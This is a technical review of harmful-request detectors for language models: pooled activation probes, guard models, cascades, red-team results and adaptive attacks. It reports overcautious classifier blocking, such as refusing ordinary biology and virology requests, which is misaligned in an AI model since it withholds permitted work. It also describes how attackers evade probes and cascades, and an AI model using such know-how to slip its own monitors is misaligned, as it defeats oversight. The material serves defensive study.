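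Neither this experiment nor the 2024 paper settles whether guards or probes are generally more robust. But the experiment contradicts the claim that probes are more robust at every level of attacker access. A simple linear probe is probably most vulnerable when an attacker can see its score. A probe may do considerably better if its score stays hidden, and the best evidence for that so far comes from red-team prompts written for other classifiers.

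## Reading more tokens and more layers

A probe on the final prompt token classifies the prompt from one activation, although the model has already computed an activation for every token at every layer. The obvious defence is to use more of these activations, so that an attacker has to make a prompt look benign in many of them at once. But checking more activations also creates more chances to flag a harmless prompt.

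### From many scores to one

A linear probe can score every token of a prompt, with s(t) = w·h(t) + b for the activation h(t) of token t. The developer then needs a pooling rule, which turns the scores of all n tokens into one number to compare with the threshold. The simplest rule is the mean:

mean = [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(n)] / n

Averaging token scores can dilute the signal from a short harmful request. Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains a harmful request of ten tokens that score 6 each, while the other 990 tokens score −1 each. The mean is (60 − 990)/1,000 = −0.93, so a probe with a threshold of zero misses the request.

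Taking the maximum score avoids dilution because adding benign text can't lower the maximum. But a single stray high score is enough to flag a harmless prompt, which is how Doda's maximum rule flagged every harmless XSTest prompt.

Other rules average over short stretches of text. An exponential moving average updates a running value E at each token:

E(t) = α·s(t) + (1 − α)·E(t − 1), starting from E(0) = 0

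The prompt's score is the highest value that E reaches. Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the newest token always counts for half of the average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced a different rule to activation probes, the maximum of rolling means. It averages the scores in every window of k consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

rolling score = max over t of [s(t − k + 1) + … + s(t)] / k

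The table applies the four rules to the prompt above and to a harmless prompt of the same length. In the harmless prompt, one token scores 6 by accident and the rest score −1.

| Pooling rule | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.93 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 |
| Highest moving average, α = 0.5 | 5.99 | 2.5 |
| Highest mean of ten tokens | 6 | −0.3 |

With a threshold of zero, only the rolling mean classifies both prompts correctly. A longer window would smooth out more chance variation but dilute the signal from short requests. Kramár and colleagues use windows of 10 tokens, and *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses 16.

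An attention probe learns how much each token should count. In Kramár and colleagues' version, a small neural network first transforms each activation into a vector y(t). The probe then has two sets of learned weights, q and v:

a(t) = exp(q·y(t)) / Σ exp(q·y(j)), summed over all tokens j

pooled score = Σ a(t)·[v·y(t)], summed over all tokens t

The first line gives each token its share of the attention, and v·y(t) is the token's score. A probe can have several pairs of q and v, called heads, and add up their results. As each token arrives, the probe updates only two stored numbers per head, so the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

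The attention shares add up to 1, so a long enough prompt can still dilute a request. If each of the ten harmful tokens in the example counts 50 times as much as an ordinary token, the pooled score is 1.35. With the same request in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the score drops to −0.97.

Kramár and colleagues designed two alternatives for this reason. MultiMax drops the shares and takes each head's highest token score:

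MultiMax score = Σ over heads of max over t of [v·y(t)]

The rolling attention probe keeps the shares but applies them only within a window. It computes an attention-weighted average for each window of ten tokens and takes the highest one:

rolling attention score = max over windows of { Σ a(t)·[v·y(t)] / Σ a(t) }

Both sums run over the tokens in the window, so text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the result.

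Pooling does not always help. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared pooling rules across 20 domains, using texts of at most 512 tokens. A probe on the last token had an average AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. In texts this short, the last token's activation may already summarise everything relevant, and the others would then mostly add noise.

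### Training when only the whole conversation has a label

Probes that run while the model writes have a related problem in training. They must score every token, but each training example has a single label for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text, and one later turns harmful. If every token inherits the label of its exchange, the shared opening is labeled harmful in one example and harmless in the other. The probe fits these labels best by giving the opening a 50% probability of being harmful, even though it is harmless.

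Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to training to deal with this. They average the probe's scores over a sliding window of M tokens, with M = 16:

z(t) = [s(t) + s(t − 1) + … + s(t − M + 1)] / M

A single odd token then can't produce a high value by itself. They also weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe currently judges that position to be:

loss = Σ u(t)·BCE( sigmoid(z(t)), y ), with u(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ)

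Here y is the label of the exchange, and the constant τ, set to 1, controls how much more weight high scores get.

Suppose a harmful exchange has two positions, a harmless opening where z is −3 and a harmful continuation where z is 3. Without the weights, the opening has a loss of 3.05 and the continuation 0.05, so training would mostly raise the score of the harmless opening. The softmax gives the opening a weight of only 0.25%, which cuts its contribution to less than 0.01. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score with almost no increase in the loss.

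In a harmless exchange with the same two scores, the score of 3 is a false alarm. It has a loss of 3.05 and gets 99.75% of the weight, so training pushes it down hard. This suits a system in which one flag blocks the rest of the answer.

These weights apply only to the training loss. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes the method as a pooling rule that takes a softmax-weighted average across windows, but Cunningham and colleagues write that their finished probe outputs a running score. It uses an exponential moving average instead of the window because that requires storing only one number.

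They tested the method on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had sought harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks got through. More got through when they left out either the averaging or the weighting, and the most got through when they left out both. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens also did worse.

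The 1.4% comes from a static test, which also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the answer. Cunningham and colleagues say this rule may understate the attackers' success. A probe on the final prompt token must classify the prompt before the answer begins, so its recall isn't comparable with the 1.4% figure.

The 0.1% refusal rate also doesn't show that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers in the same comparison. Scientists' questions are the most likely to resemble questions about weapons.

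### Google's comparison on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Kramár and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of pooling rules in their study of cyber-misuse prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained nearly all the probes on 3,175 prompts, none very long, using activations from a layer halfway through the model. The tests included known jailbreaks and prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request appeared at the beginning, at the end, or shortly before the end of a large amount of computer code.

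The table shows the share of benign prompts each probe flagged and the share of attacks it missed. The benign conversations discuss cybersecurity over several turns without becoming malicious.

| Probe | Ordinary prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Benign conversations flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Long attacks missed | Red-team prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 8.20% | 70.48% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
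| Linear, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 75.41% | 2.95% | 1.73% | 14.15% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.28% | 2.40% | 87.88% | 43.39% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 4.92% | 3.33% | 1.34% | 35.50% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 3.28% | 5.17% | 0.4% | 44.78% |
| Trained as attention, used as MultiMax | 1.88% | 43.97% | 70.49% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 3.94% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 11.48% | 2.41% | 3.03% | 42.46% |

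Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling attention probe for further experiments. It missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks and 3.03% of long attacks, while the mean-pooled linear probe missed 70.48% and 99.13%. It also flagged fewer ordinary prompts.

Rolling windows explain only part of this improvement. They made no difference on known jailbreaks, where the plain attention probe missed 2.40%, practically the same as the selected probe. They helped on long attacks, where the miss rate fell from 87.88% to 3.03%. The attention probe flagged none of the long benign prompts and missed most of the long attacks, as would be expected from dilution. These results contradict Kramár and colleagues' statement that attention weighting flags too many long prompts.

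The two linear probes isolate the effect of pooling better, because the moving-average version uses the weights of a probe trained with mean pooling. Changing only the pooling rule cut missed jailbreaks from 70.48% to 2.95%, but it raised the share of benign security conversations that the probe flagged from 8.20% to 75.41%. The last two percentages are consistent with a set of only 61 conversations, so small differences in that column mean little, but an increase from five flagged conversations to 46 is large.

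The mean-pooled baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. On 12 public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, while logistic regression in earlier work had reached 0.94. They attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes. A better-trained linear probe might have missed fewer jailbreaks, although averaging would still dilute a short request in a million tokens.

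Training on long prompts is another way to fix the attention probe. The retrained probe missed 1.34% of long attacks and had about as many false positives as the selected probe, but training took 22 times as much compute.

Kramár and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best-scoring versions. It generated about 2,500 probe designs, and the two they tested further both relied on maxima over tokens, much like MultiMax. The final one flagged only 0.1% of ordinary prompts but missed 11.28% of known jailbreaks. Its overall error did not differ significantly from the selected probe's.

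### What the selected probe still misses

Better pooling helped little against the red-team prompts, which were harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The selected probe missed 42.46% of them, and the mean-pooled linear probe missed 47.56%. Better pooling counters dilution, but a story can change how the model represents the whole request, so that no window contains high-scoring tokens. This is an inference, since the study doesn't report scores for individual tokens.

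Two probes did much better on these prompts, missing 14.15% and 3.94% of them, but both flagged at least 70% of the benign security conversations. The second probe was also the only detector in the study to miss fewer than 1% of known jailbreaks, although the paper states that every technique missed at least 1%. It flagged 43.97% of long benign prompts, which makes it unusable for blocking traffic.

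The 42.46% may be lower than a determined attacker could achieve. The red-team prompts are single rewrites that were not tailored to the selected probe. Kramár and colleagues had first tried an attacker model that revised its attempts over several rounds, but it did no better than repeating the first round. GPT-5 did learn from feedback in Blandfort and Graham's test, so a stronger attacker might benefit more. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

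False positives also limit what such a probe can do alone. At a false positive rate of 0.7%, a million ordinary prompts would produce 7,000 false alarms. In an earlier version of the analysis, which gave missed attacks less weight, the selected probe flagged only 0.21% of ordinary prompts, but its miss rates were higher, at 7.67% for known jailbreaks, 9.96% for long attacks and 69.61% for red-team prompts. Google therefore passed uncertain cases to a language model.

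### Comparing whole trajectories

Pooling rules based on means or maxima ignore most of the order in which scores appear. Doda found that jailbreaks could score high in the middle and low at the end, and tried to use this order. The trajectory model takes the activations of the user's tokens in sequence and classifies the sequence by whether it looks more like those of harmful prompts or benign ones.

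It starts by reducing each activation to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which activations vary most. Doda then fitted two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to benign prompts. A hidden Markov model assumes that a sequence moves between a few unobserved states, each of which produces values around its own average. Both models have two states and assign a probability density to any sequence. For a prompt of T tokens with compressed activations z, the score is

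score = [ln p(z, harmful model) − ln p(z, benign model)] / T

If the two logarithms are −4,000 and −4,050 for a prompt of 50 tokens, the score is 50/50 = 1, and the prompt fits the harmful model better. Dividing by T keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long. Doda set the threshold on the training prompts, which included no jailbreaks.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
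|---|---|---|---|
| Final-token misses that the trajectory model caught | 236 of 250 | 106 of 118 | 310 of 328 |
| Trajectory model's recall on all jailbreaks | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| XSTest false positives, final-token probe | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| XSTest false positives, trajectory model | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

The trajectory model caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the final-token probe missed, and it flagged fewer harmless prompts. Detection and false-positive rates rarely improve together. The figures imply that only 3 to 15 of the 900 jailbreaks evaded the trajectory model but not the final-token probe.

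Part of the reason may be that the trajectory model uses different directions from the original probe. Its 64 directions, which come from principal component analysis, capture 11.5% to 33.7% of the squared difference between missed jailbreaks and benign prompts. The original probe's 64 directions capture only 2.4% to 3.5%. Both sets are the same size, so the gap comes from which directions each contains. The original probe learned its directions from plain harmful prompts, while principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most.

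Doda did not test harmless requests inside the jailbreak templates, so the trajectory model may be reacting to the templates themselves. Prompt length could also affect the scores. Within each set of prompts, longer prompts tended to score somewhat higher, with correlations of up to 0.48. Jailbreak templates are typically much longer than XSTest questions, so length could affect a comparison between the two sets more than a comparison within either.

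Doda presents the model as a diagnostic tool rather than a detector ready for use, and leaves robustness to adaptive attacks for future work. Such attacks may well succeed, since Bailey and colleagues' attacks fooled a detector that measured how far an activation lay from typical benign ones. An attacker with full access could similarly attack the trajectory model by looking for a prompt whose activations fit the benign sequence model. The attacker would have to control many tokens at once, which may be harder, but nobody has reported trying.

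### Several layers at once

A detector can also use activations from more layers. The probe that let through 1.4% of attacks used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, with the activations joined into one long vector. When Cunningham and colleagues restricted it to fewer layers, more attacks got through. Using every layer adds little computation. They calculate that an all-layer probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

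*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) presents Sentinel, which uses the last prompt token's activations at only five to eight layers, depending on the model. To choose the layers, the researchers trained a small classifier on each one and tested it on harmful prompts that they had reworded or framed in various ways. They kept layers whose classifiers were accurate and made different mistakes from one another, then trained a final classifier on the joined activations.

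This design relies on the finding that no single layer caught every kind of disguise. When misleading framing came before the request, early layers in two of the models still detected the harm but late layers often did not. Framing after the request mostly affected the middle layers. The researchers also report that some disguises reduced the models' refusals by 41% but lowered the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%.

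Liu and colleagues used only the last token because averaging over all tokens lowered accuracy on one test set by about 60 percentage points, to 33.2%. That is worse than guessing, so dilution is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The classifier that used the average probably learned a pattern in training that led to wrong predictions on the new prompts.

On three collections of prompts for image generators, Sentinel caught between 76% and 99% of the harmful prompts, depending on the model and collection, with no reported false positives. But its training data makes shortcuts likely, because a classifier could separate the harmful and benign examples by subject alone. The harmful examples were 1,000 prompts derived from explicit images, and the benign ones were 1,000 sentences about the warmth of home life.

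The results on Labelled, a more varied collection of tweets and other texts, support this concern. Sentinel's accuracy there was about 84% for all six models. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 84% of the items are harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have been about as accurate. They also imply that Sentinel flagged between 91% and nearly 100% of the benign items. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, Sentinel caught only 5% to 26% of the harmful items. Llama Guard 3 caught only 4%, so the labels in this collection may be hard for any detector to match.

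Sentinel is still useful evidence on adaptive attacks, because Liu and colleagues attacked both a single-layer and a multi-layer version with full access to each. The attack fooled the single-layer version every time but succeeded at most 58% of the time against the multi-layer version, apparently because changes that lowered the score in early layers often raised it in deeper ones.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reading several layers makes such attacks practically infeasible, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 58%. They also cite an attack that failed consistently, but it had to keep the activations close to those of a refused prompt, and a real attacker has no reason to accept that restriction. However, the attack that reached 58% only aimed to lower Sentinel's score, so the model might have refused some of the prompts that got past Sentinel.

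## Combining probes with guard models

A developer can also pair a probe with a different kind of detector, so that one may catch prompts that the other misses. A guard model is the obvious choice because it works from the text, while the probe works from the main model's activations.

An ensemble runs both the probe and the guard model on every prompt and averages their scores. A cascade runs the probe, which takes less compute, on every prompt and runs the guard model only on prompts that the probe scores high.

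### Averaging and escalating

An ensemble of a probe and a guard model computes

combined score = α·z(probe) + (1 − α)·z(guard)

Each z is a detector's raw score before the sigmoid, and α sets the probe's share of the result.

Averaging only helps if the detectors make different mistakes. Suppose each detector's scores on harmful prompts average 2 with a standard deviation σ of 1, and both use a threshold of zero. With equal weights, the combined score still averages 2, but its standard deviation is

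σ·√((1 + ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, either detector alone misses 2.3% of harmful prompts. The ensemble misses about 0.2% if ρ is 0, 1.0% if ρ is 0.5, and 2.3% if ρ is 1.

Averaging the scores lets one very low score cancel a high one. An attacker who pushes the guard's score down far enough may get through even though the probe alone would have flagged the prompt. Flagging a prompt when either score is high would close this gap, but it would also raise more false alarms. If two detectors each flag 0.1% of benign prompts, and never the same ones, together they would flag 0.2%.

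A cascade never re-examines the prompts its first stage lets through, so the first stage limits the recall of the whole system. If the first stage escalates 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 93.1%. A perfect second stage would raise that only to 98%.

Developers set a low threshold for escalating prompts from the probe to the guard model, because escalating a benign prompt uses some computation but doesn't refuse the user anything. The low threshold also makes the probe harder to evade, since an attacker's prompt has to score below it instead of below the higher threshold the probe would use if it refused prompts on its own.

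The first stage can screen for topic instead of harm. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's two-stage safeguards begin with a fast classifier that checks only whether the content concerns a high-risk topic such as biology. An attacker would have to hide the subject of the request, not just its purpose, to evade that stage.

### How much the errors differ

Cunningham and colleagues compared three detectors on their red-team exchanges about weapons: a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4, a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and another guard about a third as large. They ranked the exchanges by each detector's score and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was lower between the probe and the larger guard than between the two guards, although all three detectors were trained on the same kind of data.

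Low correlation between detectors' scores doesn't by itself show that combining them helps, because a detector with very noisy scores would also correlate poorly with the others. The better evidence is that averaging the probe's and the larger guard's scores let through far fewer attacks than using either alone, while averaging the two guards' scores brought only a modest gain.

The researchers chose α for each pair on the same exchanges they used to measure the result, which makes the ensembles look better than they are. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger guard, so choosing α this way can't explain much of the improvement. A more serious limitation is that the test was static, and someone attacking this pair might find prompts that lower both scores.

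Google's results on cyber-misuse prompts show a similar difference. Kramár and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each prompt as a guard would, and tested it on the same collections as their selected probe.

| Measure | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Benign security questions flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Benign security conversations flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% |
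| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Red-team prompts missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe did better on known jailbreaks, and Flash did better on harmful requests retold as stories and on attacks that built up over several turns. The totals don't show which prompts each detector missed, but they imply that Flash caught and the probe missed at least 21.8% of all the red-team prompts, and that the probe caught and Flash missed at least 6.3% of all the known jailbreaks.

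### What a cascade costs

The 2025 study of cheap monitors by Cunningham and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives the cost of a cascade as

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage escalates. The formula ignores harmful prompts because they are a negligible part of real traffic.

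The study paired different first stages with the same second stage, a classifier as large as the main model. The two best first stages were a probe with an exponential moving average and a copy of the main model's final layer retrained as a classifier. Either one cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. When the compute budget was under 5% of what the large classifier uses, the probe was the better choice because it adds almost no compute. These compute figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real sizes of its models confidential.

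Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. A cascade of this kind can't catch an attack that the large classifier would miss, so the gain must come from fewer false alarms. The first stage filtered out some harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged, which the researchers attribute to uncorrelated errors.

The researchers warn that the gain may disappear under attack. If an attacker finds prompts that reliably score low on the weak first stage, those prompts never reach the strong classifier. The study's test was static, so it can't show how easy such prompts are to find.

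Google's cascade uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. For a prompt with probe score s,

- the system treats the prompt as benign if s ≤ τ₁
- a language model decides if τ₁ < s < τ₂
- the system treats the prompt as harmful if s ≥ τ₂

The probe therefore classifies prompts with very low or very high scores on its own. This saves more computation than sending every suspicious prompt to the language model, but the language model can't correct the probe's mistake when a benign prompt scores very high.

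Kramár and colleagues report that sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report a cascade that beat Flash at about 1/50 of its cost. If the escalated prompts were of average length, escalating 8% would cost about 1/12 as much as running Flash on every prompt, so the 1/50 figure probably comes from using different thresholds or from escalating mostly short prompts.

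The cascade's cost saving is much better established than its gain in accuracy. Flash had a weighted error of 2.04% and the probe 2.64%, and the error bars for most versions of the cascade overlap. The researchers also drew the cost curves from the test data, although they argue that this is harmless because only one setting varies.

Flash gave better results as the second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the comparison treated Pro's reasoning as free. Beyond a certain point, escalating more prompts increased the error, as expected if the probe correctly classifies many clear cases that the language model gets wrong.

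### Anthropic's production design

Anthropic's first cascade used a language model at each of its two stages. The first model was about a third the size of the second and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so most of the compute went to screening harmless conversations.

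The production system replaces the first stage with a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scores every exchange while the model writes. When the score passes a threshold, a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 evaluates the exchange as well. The final score is then

final score = 0.55·z(probe) + 0.45·z(guard)

The design is a cascade with an ensemble as its second stage. Since the probe uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, total compute is about 0.055, an eighth of 0.43. This matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

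Their paper doesn't give the thresholds. Suppose the system escalates an exchange when the probe's score is above −1 and refuses when the final score is above 0:

| Exchange | Probe | Guard | Final score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry homework | 1 | −4 | −1.25 | Allowed |
| Harmful, with a weak signal in the probe | −0.5 | 2 | 0.63 | Refused |
| Harmful, disguised from the guard | 2 | −3 | −0.25 | Allowed |
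| Harmful, disguised from the probe | −3 | 6, if it ran | 1.05, if computed | Allowed |

The probe wrongly flags the homework question, and the guard corrects the error. The guard also catches the second exchange, which the probe alone would have let through at a threshold of zero. In the third, the probe correctly flags the exchange, but the guard's low score outweighs the probe's. In the last, the average would have led to a refusal, but the guard never runs.

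Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusal rate in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it. Between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for refusal. Out of a million exchanges, it would have escalated about 55,000 and refused about 500, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges would have gone ahead. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues' paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, and some of the refused queries may have been harmful.

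The table compares the four systems in the paper. Costs are relative to the earlier pair of input and output classifiers.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two guard models | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

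The production system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Escalating only 5.5% of traffic reduces compute roughly 18-fold, and most of the remaining reduction comes from a newer, more efficient guard model. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for its first-generation classifiers. The system refuses slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier or the earlier cascade.

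### What the red-teamers found

Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the production system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. No attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions about weapons.

This doesn't show that the production system is more robust than the cascade of two guard models. Red-teamers found five vulnerabilities in the cascade in 569,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. At the rate for the original input and output classifiers, the average would be 3.7, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The results better support the conclusion that replacing the first guard with a probe cut computation by a factor of eight without a visible loss of robustness.

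The campaigns also had different rules. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes should have made the attackers more effective, so the cascades probably faced a harder test.

Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. But early in the paper, they define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain. The single vulnerability, which worked on at least six of the eight, would meet that definition.

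A bounty programme also provides little evidence about attackers who are more skilled than its participants. Participants found no attack that got all eight questions answered when the cascade of two guard models was in place, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Government testers had similar success against earlier safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences. An automated system also developed a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

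In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". Zhu and colleagues also used automation to attack Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier. Attacks have still become harder to find. According to Computer Weekly, UK AISI bypassed every system it tested, but the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

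Anthropic designed the production system, organised the red-teaming and graded the answers. Outside organisations tested various versions, but the paper doesn't report their results for the production system separately, or any adaptive attack on the probe alone. Anthropic says a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output, but Bailey and colleagues repeatedly manipulated them when they had full access to the model. The production system may instead be safer because customers can't see its activations or scores.

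Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the software around the detectors could act as effective jailbreaks, because even an accurate detector doesn't help if the software doesn't apply it correctly.

### Deployed classifiers in 2026

The most public test of Anthropic's classifiers came with Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners because of its hacking ability. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude model answers instead.

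On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Their method led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considers the bypass minor because older and weaker models could do the same when it tested them.

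Anthropic then trained a new classifier and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures recall on a known attack after training against it, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic also says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and considered both extremely strong.

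It is unclear from the announcement whether a probe screens Fable 5's traffic, so the episode is evidence about deployed classifiers in general, not the probe cascade in particular. It shows how far a developer may go to accept more false positives to increase recall. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, with a much larger safety margin than in any previous release.

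Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to a weaker model, although it worked normally soon afterwards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, this happened with every prompt.

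Better training data later recovered some of the lost usefulness. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests then triggered the switch to a weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic says the classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no recall figure, so outsiders can't tell whether it now misses more of them. The classifier also still blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

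Anthropic doesn't rely on classifiers to stop every attack. IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026) reproduces a company statement that perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not seem possible today. The company says it aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to monitor use closely enough to shut down successful attacks quickly. To support this, it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. Monitoring could also hinder the trial and error that adaptive attacks need, since a customer who keeps triggering the classifiers is easier to notice than one who gets through at the first attempt.

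When it restored access, Anthropic opened a programme on a bounty platform where researchers can report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that rates a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could produce the same results.

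## Retraining the probe or the model

A developer can retrain a probe on every input that fools it, just as Anthropic trained a new classifier after the Fable 5 bypass. This makes the probe robust only if attackers eventually run out of new evasions.

### Seventy rounds of retraining

Bailey and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B by having an automated attacker and a defender take turns. In each round, the attacker searched for an input that made the model give harmful answers while the current probe scored the final prompt token as benign. The defender then trained a new probe on the activations from that attack and all the earlier ones. The attacker had full access to the model, and its inputs did not have to be real text.

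The defender used either a small neural network or an ensemble of linear probes, because a simpler probe might not have covered so many attacks. Both detectors caught every past attack but still missed the next one. After more than 70 rounds, the attacker was still finding inputs that fooled the latest probe, and the researchers saw no clear sign that the defender was making progress. The model also still answered harmful requests about half the time on average with the ensemble, and more often with the neural network.

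The result suggests that a model can produce the same harmful behaviour from a great many internal states. If there were only a few, the defender would soon have learned them all. Bailey and colleagues argue that the ensemble's failure points to more than 70 separate directions for harmfulness, though they can't rule out that the probe would become robust after many more rounds.

Geometry helps explain why 70 rounds may be too few. Each linear probe rules out everything on one side of a flat boundary. In a plane, three such boundaries can enclose the benign activations in a triangle. In d dimensions it takes at least d + 1, so enclosing activations with 4,096 dimensions takes at least 4,097 boundaries. An attacker who can only send text might run out of evasions much sooner, but Bailey and colleagues did not run the contest with real text.

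### Flagging whatever looks unusual

An anomaly detector, such as the distance-based one that Bailey and colleagues fooled, doesn't have to learn evasions one at a time. It flags anything too far from typical benign activations, so it needs no harmful examples. If the numbers in an activation vary independently, the squared distance is

distance² = Σ (hᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where μᵢ is the average of the i-th number over benign prompts and σᵢ is its standard deviation. A change of 3 in a number with a standard deviation of 1 adds 9 to the total. The same change adds only 0.09 if the standard deviation is 10.

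Using every direction makes the detector less sensitive to any single one. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent numbers that follow normal distributions. Benign prompts then have an average squared distance of 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91, and a false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 4,310. If harmful prompts shift one number by ten standard deviations, their squared distance averages only 4,196, so the detector catches about 11% of them. A linear probe on that one number would catch practically all of them. Real activations vary along far fewer directions, so the loss of sensitivity is probably smaller.

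An anomaly detector also can't tell harmful prompts from merely unusual ones. A harmless question in a rare language or an odd format could trigger it.

When Bailey and colleagues attacked the anomaly detector, the same inputs often fooled probes that read the end of the prompt, but attacks on probes did not fool the anomaly detector. The researchers speculate that evading a probe can push an activation far from benign ones, where an anomaly detector flags it, whereas evading the anomaly detector forces the activation in among the benign ones, where a probe also classifies it as benign. Adding an anomaly detector could therefore stop an attacker who knows only about the probe, but an attacker who targets the anomaly detector may get past both.

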